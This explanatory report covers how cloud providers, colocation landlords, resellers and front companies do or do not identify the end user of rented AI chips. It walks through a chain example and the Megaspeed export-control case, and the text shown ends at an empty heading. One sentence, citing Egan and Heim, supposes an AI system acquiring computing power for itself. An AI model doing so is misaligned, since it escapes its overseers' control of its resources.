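# Identifying the end user of rented AI compute behind resellers, sub-leases and colocation

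## What cloud customer identification is and why the end user matters

Cloud customer identification is how a company that rents out computers over the internet establishes who its customer is, who owns that customer and what the customer wants the service for. Banks have long done the same and call it "know your customer", or KYC. Researchers, companies and governments now want firms that rent out AI chips to do it too, but this is difficult because several firms are often involved in supplying the same chips. One company may own the chips, a second house them, a third rent them out and a fourth resell them. The end user, which is the organization whose work runs on the chips, may not be named in any of the first three companies' records.

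### Owning, housing and renting chips

Training an AI model takes vast numbers of simple calculations at once. General-purpose processors are good enough for ordinary software, but AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), whose best-known maker is Nvidia, or similar chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. A large model needs many of these chips working in parallel during training, and it needs chips again whenever someone uses it. People in the industry call this processing capacity "compute".

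The chips sit in data centers, buildings that power, cool and connect computers. One advanced GPU can draw 700 watts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), and industry analysts reserve "hyperscale" for sites above 100 megawatts, about the consumption of 80,000 American households. Few organizations that need compute want to build at that scale. A company that has bought chips can instead place them in someone else's building, an arrangement called colocation. The landlord typically provides the building, power, cooling, network connection and physical security, and the tenant brings the servers, according to TechTarget's dictionary entry *colocation (colo)*. The landlord knows who leases each room or cage, but the tenant decides what the machines inside compute.

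Many users rent computing hardware through the cloud instead of owning it. They log in over a network, perhaps from another continent. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the kind of cloud that matters most for AI training, the customer rents servers, storage and networks and runs its own software on them. In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole physical machines and controls every program on them.

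Some of the best-known AI companies rent their compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five American "hyperscalers", the companies that lead in building data centers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. All of them except Meta are also major cloud companies that rent out part of what they own. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from these firms and from other cloud providers such as CoreWeave, one of the smaller "neoclouds" that mainly rent out AI chips.

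A supplier has more control over a chip it rents out than over one it sells. Once a chip has gone abroad, nobody can recall it or control its use (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*), whereas a provider can cut off a renter at any moment. The provider also meters each account for billing, so it can see and limit how much compute each customer uses, as Heim and Egan later told the US government in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*. Both advantages depend on the account holder being the user. If the account belongs to a reseller, a firm that buys cloud capacity and sells it on under its own contract, the provider sees only the reseller's total usage and cannot cut off one of the reseller's customers without cutting off all of them.

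### How a bank identifies a customer

Suppose Ana Ruiz goes to a bank in Ohio to open an account for her bakery company. The bank checks that the company exists, then has to find the people who own it. A family holding company owns 70 percent of the bakery and Ana's brother owns the other 30. Ana owns 80 percent of the holding company and a cousin owns 20. Multiplying the shares through each layer gives Ana 56 percent of the bakery (0.8 × 0.7), her brother 30 percent and the cousin 14.

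A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company, even through other companies. The ownership threshold for US banks is 25 percent, according to *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering. So the bank must identify Ana and her brother but need not identify the cousin. It must also identify someone who controls the company, regardless of how much that person owns, so it identifies the hired manager who runs the bakery too. The bank records each person's name, date of birth, address and Social Security number or foreign equivalent, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

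The holding company is the bakery's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. The bank mostly uses it to trace the bakery's ownership to Ana. An export official cares about the holding company itself, because several US rules on AI chips depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, makes this explicit in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Under BIS rules, a seller needs a license to ship advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the company itself is in, say, Singapore.

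Besides establishing who the customer is, the bank must understand what the account is for, so that it can judge the risk, and keep watching for transactions that do not fit. In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to repeat the ownership check each time an existing customer opens another account, but the basic duties remain. Egan and Heim modeled their scheme for compute on these duties. Providers would collect information on customers whose computation exceeds a set amount, look for fraud, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

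### Who wants the end user known, and why

Export-control agencies have the most immediate reason to identify the end user. The United States restricts which companies may buy its best AI chips, but until November 2026 those restrictions applied mostly to the physical chips. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explained that July that US rules did not generally prevent a data center from selling remote access to a customer in a country where the chips could not be sent without a license. Chinese companies bought such access. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites press reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center.

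The total amount of compute that restricted companies rent is unknown. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated a range in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip. The lower bound, 670,000, comes from press reports of particular deals. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 and subtracted those held by Chinese buyers, companies that do not rent out chips, and the American AI developers, which left about 9 million. That figure covers all the compute available to rent to any customer, and King thinks the true amount is near the bottom of the range. Even the lower bound would increase China's supply of AI compute by about 60 percent. The upper bound is about thirteen times the lower because the providers, who hold the customer records, do not publish them.

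The US government was not much better placed. In August 2026, BIS enforcement staff began listing the countries from which Chinese firms remotely access Nvidia chips, although such access was then legal, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). It was Reuters journalists who discovered, from Chinese procurement documents, that the state-linked Shenzhen University had used Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology.

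People who disagree about how to treat Chinese renters still need to know which renters are Chinese. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on cloud access because they thought American firms would lose business and China would turn to its own chips, but they called better visibility a precondition for both a ban and targeted limits. Tan describes an argument for allowing access, which is that American intelligence agencies may learn something from Chinese work on American clouds. The agencies would learn little from an account in an unknown reseller's name. Shutting out every foreign customer is the only policy that could work without finer identification, and Tan expects it to cause heavy revenue losses and disputes with other governments.

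Cybercrime investigators also need to identify end users, because the victim of an attack from a rented server sees the provider's network address, not the attacker's. The trail leads to the provider and then to whatever name is on the account. According to a legal note reposted on Longterm Wiki, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, under an emergency declaration on malicious cyber activity, that American IaaS providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Investigators may be looking for someone who used one cheap server for one afternoon, and a check that applies only to large AI clusters would not help in such a case.

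Stolen models are another reason the end user matters. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an answer. A large model has billions of them. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the data, research and computing that went into it. RAND, the research institute, calls the weights an AI organization's "crown jewels" and warns that a thief could abuse them almost without restriction.

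But the file does nothing until someone loads it onto chips, and a thief who cannot buy suitable chips at home may try to rent them in a third country. How much computing the thief needs is disputed, but it depends largely on the scale of use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training budgets level off while the computing spent on each use of a model grows a hundredfold. Serving the stolen model on the scale of today's leading products would then cost the thief far more than the developer had paid to train it. By contrast, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an 80,000 Hours interview from the period of GPT-4, emphasizes that a model that cost $78 million or more to train answers questions for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief who wants to run a mass-market service or thousands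 of automated agents must rent chips in quantities that a provider could notice. A small group with a few narrow uses in mind might need no more than an ordinary business customer does, and a check on large customers would probably miss it.

Those who want governments to oversee the most capable AI systems would use the same records for that purpose. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that compute providers keep records on frontier developers and help verify what they report, because anyone training a frontier model must get the chips somewhere. Egan and Heim add in a footnote that checking that a real legal entity is behind each account would also make it harder for an AI system to acquire computing power for itself.

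Critics call customer identification surveillance. The reply in Issues in Science and Technology is that it covers who the customer is and not the content of its work, as a bank knows its depositors without reading their letters. That answer is fair for names and owners but weaker where a rule also depends on what the chips are doing. The US rule of November 2026, for example, exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts to show people, so a provider that relies on the exemption has to learn something about the customer's work.

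### Why no firm need know the last customer

Each firm in a compute chain has a contract with its direct customer and collects that customer's name, address, bank details and a phone contact because it wants to be paid. It has no such reason to collect these details for its customer's customer, who owes it nothing. The direct customer also has a good reason to withhold them, because a supplier that has a reseller's client list could sell to those clients directly.

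Even a careful check of the customer can miss the end user. If Ana lets the florist next door pay his takings into her bakery's account, the bank's file on the bakery stays complete and correct, but the florist is not in it. The bank might notice the odd deposits. A compute provider has less to notice, because the bill for a rented chip running at full load looks much the same whoever is using it. Providers could look more closely at what runs on their machines, but Tan notes that they generally say they do not, partly to protect customers' privacy, and with bare-metal rental the renter controls the software anyway.

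Every firm in the chain can honestly identify its own customer, yet only the last may know who the end user is. American law did little to change this for a long time. As late as spring 2026, *Issues in Science and Technology* wrote that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify even their direct customers. BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), reaches further down the chain for large amounts of compute in overseas data centers, because it covers "direct or indirect access" by companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.

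### Lawful resale and concealment

None of this makes an intermediary suspicious. Companies resell cloud capacity because they bought too much of it, because they add software or support, or because they speak the customer's language and accept its currency. Concealment means giving a false account of who will use the chips or where they are, or using a front company, which contracts in its own name to hide the party it acts for. From the top of the chain, a reseller and a front company can look identical, as each is a firm with a contract and an unnamed customer behind it. But when someone with the right to ask wants to know who the customer is, a reseller, unlike a front company, can name it and produce the contract, though it may first want a promise of confidentiality.

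Whether a user is hidden and whether the law restricts that user are separate matters. A company may rent through an intermediary only to keep a new product secret from competitors, and break no rule. In May 2026, Tan described the reverse case, in which restricted Chinese firms rented more or less openly, and judged those rentals perfectly legal. Many of them may now need a license. BIS's November rule also takes positions on the legality of some earlier arrangements, which Morrison Foerster regards as contestable in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

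Both kinds of conduct can come up at one company. Megaspeed International, of Singapore, sells Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, a business it can run openly. Separately, Singapore's government confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated the company over "potential false declarations" about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026). US authorities are looking into whether Megaspeed broke export controls. Investigators have to separate who rented the computing power from whether anyone lied about the machines, because a truthful answer about the renters would not settle where the servers went.

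## Tracing each link between chip owner and end user

Suppose a company in Singapore owns 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which sit in a colocation hall in Malaysia. The company leases them all to a neocloud. The neocloud rents 200 chips to its own customers and rents the other 800 to a reseller as bare-metal servers. The reseller's customer is a front company acting for an AI developer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The developer's engineers log in and train a model, so the developer is the end user.

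An export official who knows only that the chips are in Malaysia would probably start with the Singapore company and work downward. Each firm keeps records for its own business reasons, such as billing and repairs, so the official's progress depends on what those records contain.

### The seller and the owner

The company that sold the servers had a contract for a single delivery. It knows the buyer, the price, the delivery address and the servers' serial numbers. In its guidance, BIS expects the seller to ask for more. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' guide *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), BIS's warning signs include a buyer that will not disclose where its ultimate parent is headquartered, a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the chips, and a cloud company that cannot affirm that none of its users is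 headquartered in China.

The seller therefore has to look past its buyer to the people who might rent the chips. But it asks about them before delivery, when the neocloud may not have found its customers yet, and an honest answer can soon go out of date. After delivery, the seller may hear about a failed chip or a broken fan, but the neocloud can get these replaced without naming the user.

The Singapore company is a leasing vehicle, which means it exists mainly to own equipment and collect rent on it. Its lease with the neocloud specifies the machines, the term and the rent. It probably looked at the neocloud's accounts before signing, and it sees the payments come in. Once it has given up the administrator passwords, it cannot see what the machines are doing, and it may employ nobody who could interpret usage records. The neocloud owes the same rent whether the chips are busy or idle,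 so the owner can run its business without learning who the neocloud's customers are.

A lease could require more. Morgan Lewis advises data centers that lease out their own equipment to specify in the lease who will give exporters the information they need for a license. In January 2025 the US government introduced a scheme for approving data centers in advance, but decided in May not to enforce it. Under the scheme, a chip owner that could not certify everything about a site itself had to name the other companies involved in running it, according to the filing notice *New BIS License Types C76* (2025). The official would probably have learned the neocloud's name from this list, but not the names of its customers.

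### Why the landlord may see only a tenant and a power bill

The landlord's customer is the Singapore company. According to *Colocation 101*, a guide by the colocation company Csquare, the tenant brings the network switches, operating systems and applications as well as the servers.

Landlords vet their tenants mostly to guard against unpaid bills. They may run credit checks, ask for financial reports or take a deposit, according to Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model* (2026). The landlord may therefore know a lot about the Singapore company's finances but know the neocloud only as the employer of technicians who sign in at the gate.

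The landlord's instruments measure the building. At Equinix, a large colocation company, they record the power draw on each circuit, the temperature and humidity in cabinets and cages, and the condition of the electrical and cooling equipment, according to *From the Cluster to the Circuit* (Frazão and Arnaud, 2026). Different software schedules the computing jobs and monitors the chips, network and storage. Equinix has begun feeding its readings into Nvidia's version of that software so that building and computing staff can deal with faults together. This connection would not give the landlord the name of the neocloud's customer unless the cluster's operator also shared its account records.

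At full load, the 1,000 chips draw about 700 kilowatts regardless of who uses them, not counting the rest of the servers. Morgan Lewis notes that some colocation contracts charge for reserved capacity rather than actual use, in which case the bill would not even show whether the chips were on. BIS export control guidance advises closer scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more, and it would take several clusters of this size to reach that threshold.

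The landlord also sells cross-connects, the cables that join a tenant's equipment to a carrier or to another tenant, so it can tell the official which carrier to ask. But the traffic passes through the tenant's switches and is usually encrypted.

Some landlords know more. Frazão and Arnaud mention a service in which Equinix staff install, monitor and maintain a customer's own Nvidia equipment. People who maintain a cluster are likely to learn who reports outages, so the official should ask what services the tenant buys before ruling out the landlord as a source.

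Other landlords know less about who uses their space because another company has resold it. Verizon's *Equinix Colocation Resale* (2024) sets out terms on which Verizon sells Equinix space and power to its own customers. In its license terms for US federal customers, Equinix forbids a customer to sublicense its space without written consent. However, such a clause might not apply to a neocloud that rents out computing power over a network, because it hands over no floor space. Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* also covers anyone who gets access to its services through a customer, but the customer has to make sure that those people comply.

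### What the cloud operator sees

The neocloud is the highest firm in the chain that can observe the chips in use by technical means, and how well it can do so depends on what it sells.

In a managed cloud, the operator runs the software that customers use to start machines, store files and schedule jobs. Every request goes through an account, so the operator can look up who logged in, when and from which network address, how many chips the job used and where the data went. It may not know what the job was for, but it can tell users apart and notice if many people share one account.

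In a bare-metal rental, the renter installs its own operating system, creates its own user accounts and can run its own scheduling software, so the renter holds the records of who submitted which job. The neocloud can still see which servers are on, how hot they are, how much data passes through its switches and which network addresses the servers communicate with, but not the user accounts, files or job names. H100 servers usually hold eight chips, so the reseller's 800 chips are 100 servers. If the reseller split those servers among five customers, the neocloud might not be able to tell.

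Network addresses can help, but they do not identify a company, because an address may belong to a telephone carrier or to a virtual private network that relays traffic for thousands of people. If a Chinese address connected to the 800 chips, the neocloud would have reason to question the reseller, but a Singaporean address would not prove that the user was Singaporean.

Cloud companies have also tended to collect little information when a customer signs up. Before proposing its identification rule in 2024, the Commerce Department asked what providers collected. Commenters replied that providers had no uniform set of information but normally collected an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). When compute is resold, the cloud company doesn't get the end customer's payment method,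 because that customer pays the reseller.

### What hyperscalers require of their resellers

The neocloud's contract with its reseller would be private. The hyperscalers run large resale programs on standard terms, some of them public, and these terms differ a good deal in how they treat the customer's name.

Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells to wholesalers called distributors, which supply smaller resellers. AWS's *Distribution Seller Program Terms* (2021) allow two arrangements. In the first, the end customer has its own account, with its legal name in the company field, and accepts AWS's customer agreement. In the second, the end customer uses an account that belongs to the distributor, the company field shows the distributor's name, and the end customer's only contract is with the reseller.

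Payments do not identify a reseller's customer to AWS, even when the customer has its own account. AWS's *Program Guide for End Customers* (2024) specifies that the account carries the customer's name and email address but the distributor's billing and tax details. *AWS Control Tower Best Practices for AWS Solution Providers*, by DeMuth and McCormick, explains that a reseller can also put several customers under one paying account. AWS then has a single payer for all of them.

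A customer may have good reasons to use an account in someone else's name. SoftwareOne, a large reseller, recommends in *AWS Account Resale Models* that customers let it own their accounts. It offers to protect the main login and restore access if a customer is locked out. The official should not treat a missing customer name as a sign of concealment when the reseller advertises the arrangement as a security service.

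AWS has another way to get the name. Under the AWS terms of 2021, the distributor had to send a monthly report listing each account's end customer by company name, email domain, city, country and postal code, along with the reseller's name. This included accounts in the distributor's name. However, the information came from the reseller, and AWS relied on the reseller to get it right. Resellers also had to stop customers from sharing logins to distributor accounts with anyone except the customers' own agents and subcontractors. The exception is reasonable, but it allows a company to use the account without appearing in any report, so the official should ask for a list of subcontractors.

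Microsoft has a more direct relationship with the end customer. The reseller sends the bills, but according to Microsoft's *Cloud Solution Provider (CSP) program guide, agreements, price lists, and offers*, the customer must accept Microsoft's own agreement before the reseller can place an order for it. In its agreement with resellers, Microsoft defines a customer as a legal entity that acquires the product for use, not resale, and makes the administrator logins the customer's property.

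Microsoft checks the customer itself. Its *Customer account verification* describes a review of the company's legal name, address and, where the country requires it, registration number. The review usually takes one to three business days, and Microsoft blocks new purchases until it is over. This would catch an invented company or a false address. The front company in the example would probably pass, because it is a real company with a real address. The details Microsoft lists do not include the company's owners or parent. The front company would falsely present itself as the user by signing as a customer, but a business register would not reveal that.

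| | AWS, customer's own account | AWS, distributor's account | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name on the account | End customer | Distributor | End customer |
| End customer's agreement for using the service | With AWS | With the reseller | With Microsoft |
| Who bills the end customer | Reseller or distributor | Reseller or distributor | Reseller |
| Who holds the main administrator login | End customer | Distributor, unless it passes the login on | End customer |
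| How the cloud company learns the customer's name | Account record and monthly report | Monthly report | Account record, which Microsoft verifies |

Google Cloud's general rule resembles Microsoft's. Its terms of service bind customers who buy through an independent reseller, but *Exemptions to requirement for resold customers to enter into direct terms* lists exceptions, including public bodies, customers with a billing address in Saudi Arabia and any customer that Google agrees in writing to exempt. Google can also exempt a reseller, which exempts every customer that buys Google Cloud Platform services through it. An official who hears that Google has a contract with every resold customer should ask whether the reseller involved has an exemption.

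None of these programs covers a customer that signs up directly and then rents the capacity to others without telling the provider. Microsoft forbids direct Azure customers to rent out or resell the service unless their agreement allows it, and AWS warns companies joining its partner network that membership does not authorize them to resell. A customer that ignores such a ban won't file monthly reports, so finding it requires inspections and usage records instead.

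### Who has to screen the end customer

The standard terms leave much of the legal screening to the reseller. Under a template reseller contract from AWS (2018), the reseller was "solely responsible" for reselling lawfully and for the compliance of any sellers beneath it. The reseller also had to promise that it, those sellers, their owners and the banks they used to pay AWS were not on a sanctions list. This promise did not cover end customers. The reseller had to obey export and sanctions law when choosing them, but the contract did not require it to tell AWS how it had checked.

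AWS let a reseller sell to another reseller and required the two to agree their terms "without any involvement of AWS". AWS would then depend on the second reseller to tell the first who the customer was, and on the first to tell the distributor.

Microsoft requires its resellers to follow government restrictions on end users, end uses and destinations. It may audit them, and they must keep records for at least two years after leaving the program, so the records could still be available to an official who starts investigating late. Before a reseller can bill customers directly, it must sell through a distributor for at least 12 months and have $1 million in revenue from the program, according to Microsoft's *Cloud Solution Provider authorization requirements*. Since December 2025, Microsoft has also checked that a reseller is eligible before a transaction goes ahead. These checks make it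 less likely that a reseller is a shell company, but they do not identify the reseller's customers.

Resellers also pass the duty to their customers. Connection, which resells Google Cloud, makes the customer responsible for complying with export-control and sanctions law. Under such terms, the cloud company relies on the reseller's promise, and the reseller relies on the customer's. If the customer is a front company, its promise is worthless, and the reseller's promise depends on it. Morgan Lewis warns that signed statements from a counterparty may not outweigh other signs of a violation. It adds that a customer in China may be unable to sign a clause acknowledging that US export controls apply to it. The firm suggests that each party promise to share accurate information that the other needs to comply with whatever laws might apply. That clause may be more useful for tracing, because it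 entitles the supplier to that information.

Microsoft tells its resellers to know their customers, mainly to protect the resellers from fraud and bad debts. It recommends asking for payment in advance, refusing prepaid cards, learning what the customer needs the service for and watching for unusual use. A front company that paid in advance and ran its 800 chips steadily would look like a low-risk customer.

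### The reseller, the broker and the front company

The reseller in the example has a contract with the front company and knows its name, address and bank account, how many chips it ordered and who contacts the help desk. The reseller's technical access varies. Depending on a setting that AWS describes, a distributor on AWS may see only a customer's usage and invoices, or it may control what the account can do and perhaps reach the customer's data. With bare-metal servers, the reseller may only forward the login details.

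An official can use a legal demand to get the reseller's name from the neocloud, but the reseller may be in another country and may not have asked its customer much. If the reseller never recorded the customer's identity, it cannot provide it even under a legal order. One reason the Bureau of Industry and Security gave for its 2024 proposal was that foreign resellers "might not track identity".

A broker could have introduced the reseller to the front company. If a broker only makes the introduction, the supplier signs with the buyer and gets its name directly. The broker knows both sides, the price and the dates, and usually drops out once it has its commission. Its emails may still be valuable, because someone has to ask about network speeds and delivery dates before a large rental, and that person may work for the real user. If the broker buys the capacity and sells it on in its own name,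 it is acting as a reseller, and the official should expect a contract on each side of it.

The front company knows that the developer is the end user, which is what the official wants to find out. Its arrangement with the developer may be a written service contract or only an understanding between directors. Someone at the company gives the developer's engineers their logins, and someone arranges for the developer's money to reach the reseller. The firms further up the chain see a customer that exists, pays and answers its telephone. The front company is the only firm in the example that hides the end user's identity on purpose.

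### What each party in the example knows

| Party | Its contract | What its ordinary records show | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server seller | Sale to the Singapore company | Buyer, price, serial numbers, delivery address | Who rents the chips later |
| Singapore company (owner) | Lease to the neocloud; colocation with the landlord | Neocloud's name and payments, machines leased | Reseller, front company, developer |
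| Landlord | Space and power for the Singapore company | Tenant's name and finances, power draw, carriers, visitors | Who rents the computing power and for what |
| Neocloud | Rental of 800 chips to the reseller | Reseller's name and payments, which servers are on, traffic volumes, network addresses | Front company, developer, software on the servers |
| Reseller | Rental to the front company | Front company's name and payments, logins issued, help requests | Developer and its parent |
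| Front company | Rental from the reseller; arrangement with the developer | Developer's name and payments, probably its parent | Perhaps what the developer is training |
| Developer | Arrangement with the front company | Its own owners, staff and work | Perhaps who owns the chips |

No party has both the serial numbers and the developer's name, so the official has to join the records. The lease lists the serial numbers of the machines that went to the neocloud, and the neocloud's allocation records show which 100 of them it gave the reseller and from what date. The reseller's order book then has to show that those machines, and not some that it rented elsewhere, went to the front company. The official needs to match dates as well as serial numbers, because a neocloud can move a customer to other servers when a machine fails. The customer using a particular chip today may not be the one who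 used it in March.

### How much information survives four links

The official might instead ask only the Singapore company and rely on suppliers to pass the question down the chain. The chain has four links, running from the owner to the neocloud, the reseller, the front company and finally the developer. Suppose, for illustration, that at each link the supplier correctly identifies its customer 90 percent of the time and passes the information up 90 percent of the time, ending with the owner's report to the official.

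One link then works with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Two links both work 66 percent of the time, and three all work 53 percent of the time. All four work, and the official learns the truth, in about 43 percent of cases (0.81⁴), even though every firm does each part of its job nine times out of ten. For the official to learn the truth 90 percent of the time, the firms would have to succeed at each of the eight steps about 98.7 percent of the time.

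The official can do better by approaching each firm directly. No firm then has to pass information up the chain, so only the four identifications have to be right, which happens in 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of cases. To do this, the official needs the power to demand records from every firm, possibly in several countries.

Multiplying the percentages assumes that the links fail independently, meaning that a failure at one does not make a failure at another more likely. That may be reasonable for typing errors and lost files, but it is too optimistic if one party controls several links. Suppose the developer's agent secretly owns both the reseller and the front company. The reseller knows who the user is and will not tell the neocloud. The chance that the official learns the user's identity is then close to zero, however careful the neocloud and the chip owner are.

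An average success rate can hide chains that someone is deliberately blocking. Suppose an agent controls both the reseller and the front company in 10 of every 100 chains and always blocks the answer. In the other 90 chains, each of those two links works 90 percent of the time. Across all 100 chains, each of the two links still works 81 percent of the time, as before. The overall success rate even rises, from 43 to 48 percent, because more of the failures now fall in the same chains. But the success rate is zero in the agent's 10 chains, which are the ones the official most wants to trace.

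Common control also undermines cross-checking. If the reseller and the front company were each wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, both would be wrong only 1 percent of the time, so two matching statements would be good evidence. But if the same person dictated both statements, the second adds no evidence. The official then needs evidence from outside the agent's control, such as the neocloud's network records or a bank's record of who funded the front company's payments.

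## Documented chains and the link that failed in each

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that sells Chinese firms computing power from Southeast Asian data centers, resembles the invented chain in several ways. Singapore's police, two US government departments and several newspapers have each published some of the details, so an outsider can follow the chips and the money through most of the links. But nobody has shown publicly whose work ran on the chips, or whether any of them went to China.

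### How Megaspeed got its chips

In 2023, the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road, whose owners include China's central government, split off its Singapore operation and renamed it Megaspeed, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). US license rules depend on a company's ultimate parent, so it mattered whether Megaspeed had really separated from 7Road.

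Nvidia's compliance team concluded that a company based outside China wholly owned and operated Megaspeed, and that there were no Chinese shareholders. The corporate filings are consistent with this, listing a Singaporean businessman's shell company as the owner. But a reporter who went to the shell company's address found an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach him. *THE MEGASPEED MYSTERY* (Cheong and Lim, 2025) traced Monster Investment, which the businessman owns, to a co-working space that had no record of it. The filings alone were therefore weak evidence of who controlled a company spending billions of dollars. These findings do not prove that the businessman was standing in for someone else, since many honest holding companies have only a mailing address.

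Most of the servers came from Aivres Systems of San Jose, California. The corporate data service WireScreen identifies Aivres as the US subsidiary of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. In 2023 the US government put Inspur on its Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive American technology. Aivres was not on the list. Legal experts told the Times that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it was a US company, so nobody had to lie about it for the sale to be legal. In December 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson said Nvidia was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it, according to *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

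Aivres shipped the servers to Speedmatrix, a subsidiary that Megaspeed had set up in Malaysia in early 2024. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology worth nearly $2 billion. One air shipment from Los Angeles in June 2024 contained $25.4 million worth of servers with Nvidia H800 chips. A reporter who visited the importer's address listed for that shipment found a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign over it.

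Published totals for Megaspeed's business vary because they count different things. The $2 billion covers one importer in one country. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to earlier reporting cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed also arranged nearly $12 billion in orders for chips destined for Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The highest figure, $13.3 billion, comes from 110 internal contract approvals that Reuters reviewed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, notes that this total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it does not measure the value of chips delivered.

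### What Alibaba's subsidiary paid for

Megaspeed's best-documented customer, Apex Enterprise Solutions, did not hide behind a front company. It is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and its registered address is in a building that Alibaba leases, according to Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.

In March 2025 Megaspeed recorded a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems. Another entry that month, for $1.52 billion, covered 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing contract for computing power that runs until March 2028. A separate $1.1 billion agreement added 44,820 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) of capacity, due by the end of February 2026. A contract written in petaflops shows how much computing power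 Apex ordered, but not which machines supplied it.

Whether these deals were lawful depends partly on who was buying the machines. Renting chips abroad was generally legal, but US rules from 2023 were meant to stop others from acquiring restricted chips on behalf of Chinese companies. Both March entries come to about $3.45 million per system, far more than an eight-chip server costs. Each system was therefore probably a full rack with dozens of chips, and Apex's money may have covered most of the purchase price. A prosecutor could argue that Megaspeed was buying the racks for Apex, but Megaspeed could reply that the deposit was refundable, that the racks stayed in its own data centers and that a cloud company may reasonably want money before ordering so much hardware.

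The contract approvals are not enough to decide this, because Reuters could not establish which deals Megaspeed fulfilled or whether anyone obtained the export licenses that some deals might have needed. The documents also do not name the end users. Apex's parent, Alibaba, develops AI models and runs a large cloud business, so Apex could have wanted the chips for Alibaba's researchers or for its cloud customers. If Alibaba was reselling the capacity, the chain had at least one more link.

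### Where the servers went

US officials also worried that the machines themselves might be shipped to China. In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia, where Nvidia equipment was still in boxes, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times. A company could ship boxed servers elsewhere after an inspection, but it could also have left them in boxes while waiting for power or cooling. The officials had no conclusive evidence that any had gone to China.

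Malaysia's records would have helped little. The trade ministry told the Business Times that Speedmatrix rents space in Malaysian data centers and brings in its own servers (Tan 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips and has required one to re-export them only since July 2025. By the end of that month, Megaspeed had stopped receiving advanced chips. The ministry visits data centers as part of routine monitoring, but it says these visits never cleared Speedmatrix or Megaspeed. It is still checking whether anyone improperly re-exported chips.

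Bloomberg compared trade documents with the data centers it could identify and found that the data centers did not match the number of imported chips, according to Thairath, a Thai news outlet. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Nvidia replied that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centers several times and that all the chips were there. Settling the disagreement would require comparing the serial numbers on site with those in the sellers' records. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census would be more convincing if the firm also published which sales records it had checked.

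The most serious allegation, which Inquisitr attributes to Politico, is that Megaspeed used subsidiaries to help funnel hundreds of thousands of advanced processors into China. This is hard to reconcile with its reported purchases of $4.8 billion. If Megaspeed had spent all of that on 200,000 chips, it would have paid $24,000 for each, including the chip's share of the server. An H100 alone has usually cost at least that much. If the allegation is true, either Megaspeed sent nearly everything it bought to China or the group handled many more chips than $4.8 billion would cover.

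### What the authorities have established about Megaspeed

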